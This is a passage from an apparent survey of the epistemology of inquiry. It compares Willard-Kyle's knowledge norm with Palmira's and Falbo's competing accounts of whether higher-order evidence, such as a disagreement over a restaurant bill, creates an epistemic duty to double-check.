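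Willard-Kyle accepts the ignorance norm but thinks that people can also know too little to inquire. On his knowledge norm, one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. A detective should not ask who committed the murder if she does not have enough evidence to know that there was one. Someone who has no idea whether she left a burner on should ask whether she did before asking which one.

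*Suboptimal Knowledge* keeps the ignorance norm and adds that people sometimes ought to inquire into what they know. Tom knows that Helsinki is the capital of Finland, but an evil genius will destroy the planet unless Tom names the capital correctly on his first attempt. Tom clearly ought to look it up first. Let K and I now stand for Tom's knowing and inquiring. Then we have O(I) and, from the ignorance norm, O(not-(K and I)), which together entail O(not-K). So Tom's knowledge itself falls short of a norm, although the paper does not conclude that he should try to stop knowing the answer. The position is consistent, but nothing seems wrong with Tom's knowledge except that he would like to be surer. It is simpler to give up the ignorance norm and say that he knows and should check.

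### Norms that mention knowledge

Suppose that the ignorance norm or Willard-Kyle's knowledge norm is true after all. Whether someone may inquire then depends on what they know. Willard-Kyle takes this as evidence that epistemic norms govern inquiry as well as belief, since we should expect close ties between the two if they share a domain.

Willard-Kyle acknowledges an obstacle that Mona Simion has pointed out. A norm can have epistemic content, meaning that it mentions knowledge or evidence, without being an epistemic norm. His example is a duty to know one's partner's birthday, which requires knowledge but, if it exists, is a moral duty. Simion (2018), in *No Epistemic Norm for Action*, makes a parallel point with a norm about speed. The limit in town is 50 kilometres an hour, but a driver ought to stay below 30 because his sister gets carsick otherwise. This norm is about speed, but it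 is not a traffic norm. Simion classifies norms by the goals they serve. "Do not jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" is prudential because its goal is to keep people alive.

So it matters what the ignorance norm is for. If it is meant to save effort, it is no more epistemic than the advice not to go out for milk when there is plenty in the fridge. Anyone who wants something, whether milk or knowledge, has little reason to look for it once she has it. The traditional view therefore also predicts something like the ignorance norm, so the norm is weak evidence for a shared domain.

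Willard-Kyle's knowledge norm is better evidence because it is harder to explain in this way. A treasure hunter can sensibly dig where there is only a fair chance of treasure. If asking questions were just another way of pursuing a goal, a fair chance that somebody ate the cake should justify asking who ate it. Yet it sounds wrong to say "I don't know if anyone ate the cake, but who ate it?"

However, Willard-Kyle uses "inquiring" in this argument to mean wondering, which is an attitude. A traditional epistemologist could extend epistemic norms from belief to wondering without extending them to actions such as walking back to the kitchen. That would be a real concession, since Feldman thought the choice of questions was a moral or prudential matter, but it would leave out most of what Friedman wants them to cover.

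Simion's test is more helpful to Friedman than the birthday example suggests. Simion holds that epistemic norms govern actions, such as learning and judging, that characteristically aim at epistemic goods. Looking at a stove to find out whether it is off seems to be such an action, while buying chocolate is not. By this test, some norms of inquiry could well be epistemic because of the aim of the actions they govern, not because they mention knowledge. Others, such as a norm against wasting time on a tenth look, would still be practical.

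### Two diners and one bill

The ignorance norm specifies when people should not check. Michele Palmira argues that there is also an epistemic duty to check. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally, including a 20% tip. One calculates that each owes $32, and the other gets $37. They are equally good at mental arithmetic and are looking at the same bill. The first friend is right, but the disagreement is evidence that she may have miscalculated. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it is about how well she has handled her other evidence.

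In Palmira's own example, a single diner, Andrea, correctly works out that her dinner cost $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that probably disrupts mental arithmetic. The pill has in fact had no effect. Palmira thinks that people ought to double-check whenever they get strong evidence of this kind. Checking is a reliable way to find out the answer, because if the pill had worked and the bill were really $43, Andrea would have discovered it. In *The rational inquirer*, he extends the duty to cases of disagreement.

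He also uses the duty to explain why Andrea may not simply go on believing her first answer:

1. She ought to double-check whether the bill is $45.
2. If she ought to double-check, she may not treat the question as settled.
3. If she were permitted to keep her belief, she would be permitted to treat the question as settled.
4. So she is not permitted to keep her belief.

If this is right, a norm of inquiry determines what Andrea may believe, as we would expect if inquiry and belief belonged to a single normative domain.

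Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, thinks Palmira has the explanation backwards. The diner who calculated her share as $32 should check because she is no longer justified in believing that figure and needs to pay. To show this, Falbo supposes that a fire breaks out as soon as the friends disagree. Everyone escapes, but the bill burns and nobody has to pay. The diner now has no reason to redo the sum, but she is still not justified in believing that her share was $32. So the duty to check cannot be what makes the belief unjustified.

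Palmira supports the duty he proposes by appealing to criticism, much as Flores and Woodard do for duties to gather evidence in the first place. If Andrea ignores the news about the pill when she could easily check on her phone, a friend may reasonably trust her less about the bill. But Andrea both keeps her belief and fails to check, so we cannot tell which the friend is criticising. Falbo separates the two with a case in which a woman has dinner with a billionaire, Taylor. The woman is to pay the tip, which she calculates as $87 and Taylor calculates as $91. Taylor then says she isn't sure, offers to pay for everything and adds a $400 tip. Both suspend judgment and neither redoes the sum, but it would be bizarre to call Taylor irrational for not checking.

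Falbo's examples support only a norm against keeping the belief without checking it. One can comply with this norm by suspending judgment, as one can with the norm against believing that a ship is sound without having inspected it. Under this norm, the diner would have a duty to check only if she also had to believe the $32 figure. She does not have to believe it if, as Falbo holds, the disagreement removes her justification for doing so.

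Julia Staffel has suggested that such evidence puts a person back in the middle of her reasoning, where only a provisional attitude is justified until she has checked. Falbo replies with the example of Thomas, who sees a dog run past and believes it is a husky. On the way home, a friend calls it a malamute. Thomas suspends judgment and never thinks about it again. His attitude is not provisional, because he was not reasoning about the dog before his friend's remark and does not start afterwards.

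Weatherson thinks that disagreement with an equally able person who has the same evidence is a reason to double-check by a different method, but not a reason to give up a well-formed belief. The diner could then go on believing the answer is $32 while she gets out a calculator. He can say this because he thinks people can check what they know, which makes the second step of Palmira's argument doubtful. He also thinks that someone who has already confirmed her answer by a second method can usually ignore the disagreement.

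### When checking is costly or impossible

Palmira imagines that Andrea is already late to collect a friend from the airport. He agrees that she should leave without checking the bill, but he thinks she still has an epistemic duty to check, which her practical reasons outweigh. He would say the same of someone who has no interest in the answer. If Andrea stays to redo the sum and says she has just learned about the pill, her explanation makes sense to us, which Palmira takes as a sign that she is responding to a real duty. Falbo can explain this equally well, because wanting to be sure of one's answer is an understandable motive even when it is not a good enough reason to be late. On Falbo's view, checking is less worthwhile the more one gives up to do it, and the diner can suspend judgment without giving up anything.

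Palmira holds that Andrea has a duty to double-check even if she has no means of doing so. In his view, a person's inability doesn't free her from an epistemic duty, provided that people in general can control whether they double-check. He needs this claim because, if the duty lapsed, his argument would give Andrea no reason to stop believing that the bill is $45. It would be very odd if she could keep her belief because her phone had run out of battery.

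He makes an exception for cases where every possible way of checking would be unreliable, and checking therefore pointless, but he sets these aside as a form of global scepticism. However, one of Falbo's examples is fairly ordinary. Amelia is flying a small plane and calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. Redoing the calculation would not help, because she might make the same mistakes again. She should suspend judgment and land somewhere closer. Unless she has oxygen on board, a duty to double-check does not seem to explain why she should suspend judgment. Falbo's explanation is that the risk of hypoxia directly undermines Amelia's justification, and this applies whether or not she can check.

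Falbo's view is harder to defend when checking is easy. Suppose the diner has to pay, has a calculator in her hand, and suspends judgment without using it. Falbo has to say that the diner's only mistake is practical. She accepts this because she thinks lazy and incurious people can respond perfectly rationally to evidence of their own errors. Friedman would regard this result as a good reason to want a broader epistemology, but the case is a counterexample to Falbo's view only if we already think epistemic norms should help people find answers.

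Falbo concludes that epistemic norms never require anyone to inquire. Even if she is right, they might still forbid some ways of inquiring. Suppose the diner rechecks the bill by adding it up repeatedly until she gets $32 again. She is checking badly, much like Levi, who looks only for evidence that his teammates like him. This seems to be an epistemic fault, although she could have avoided it by not checking at all.
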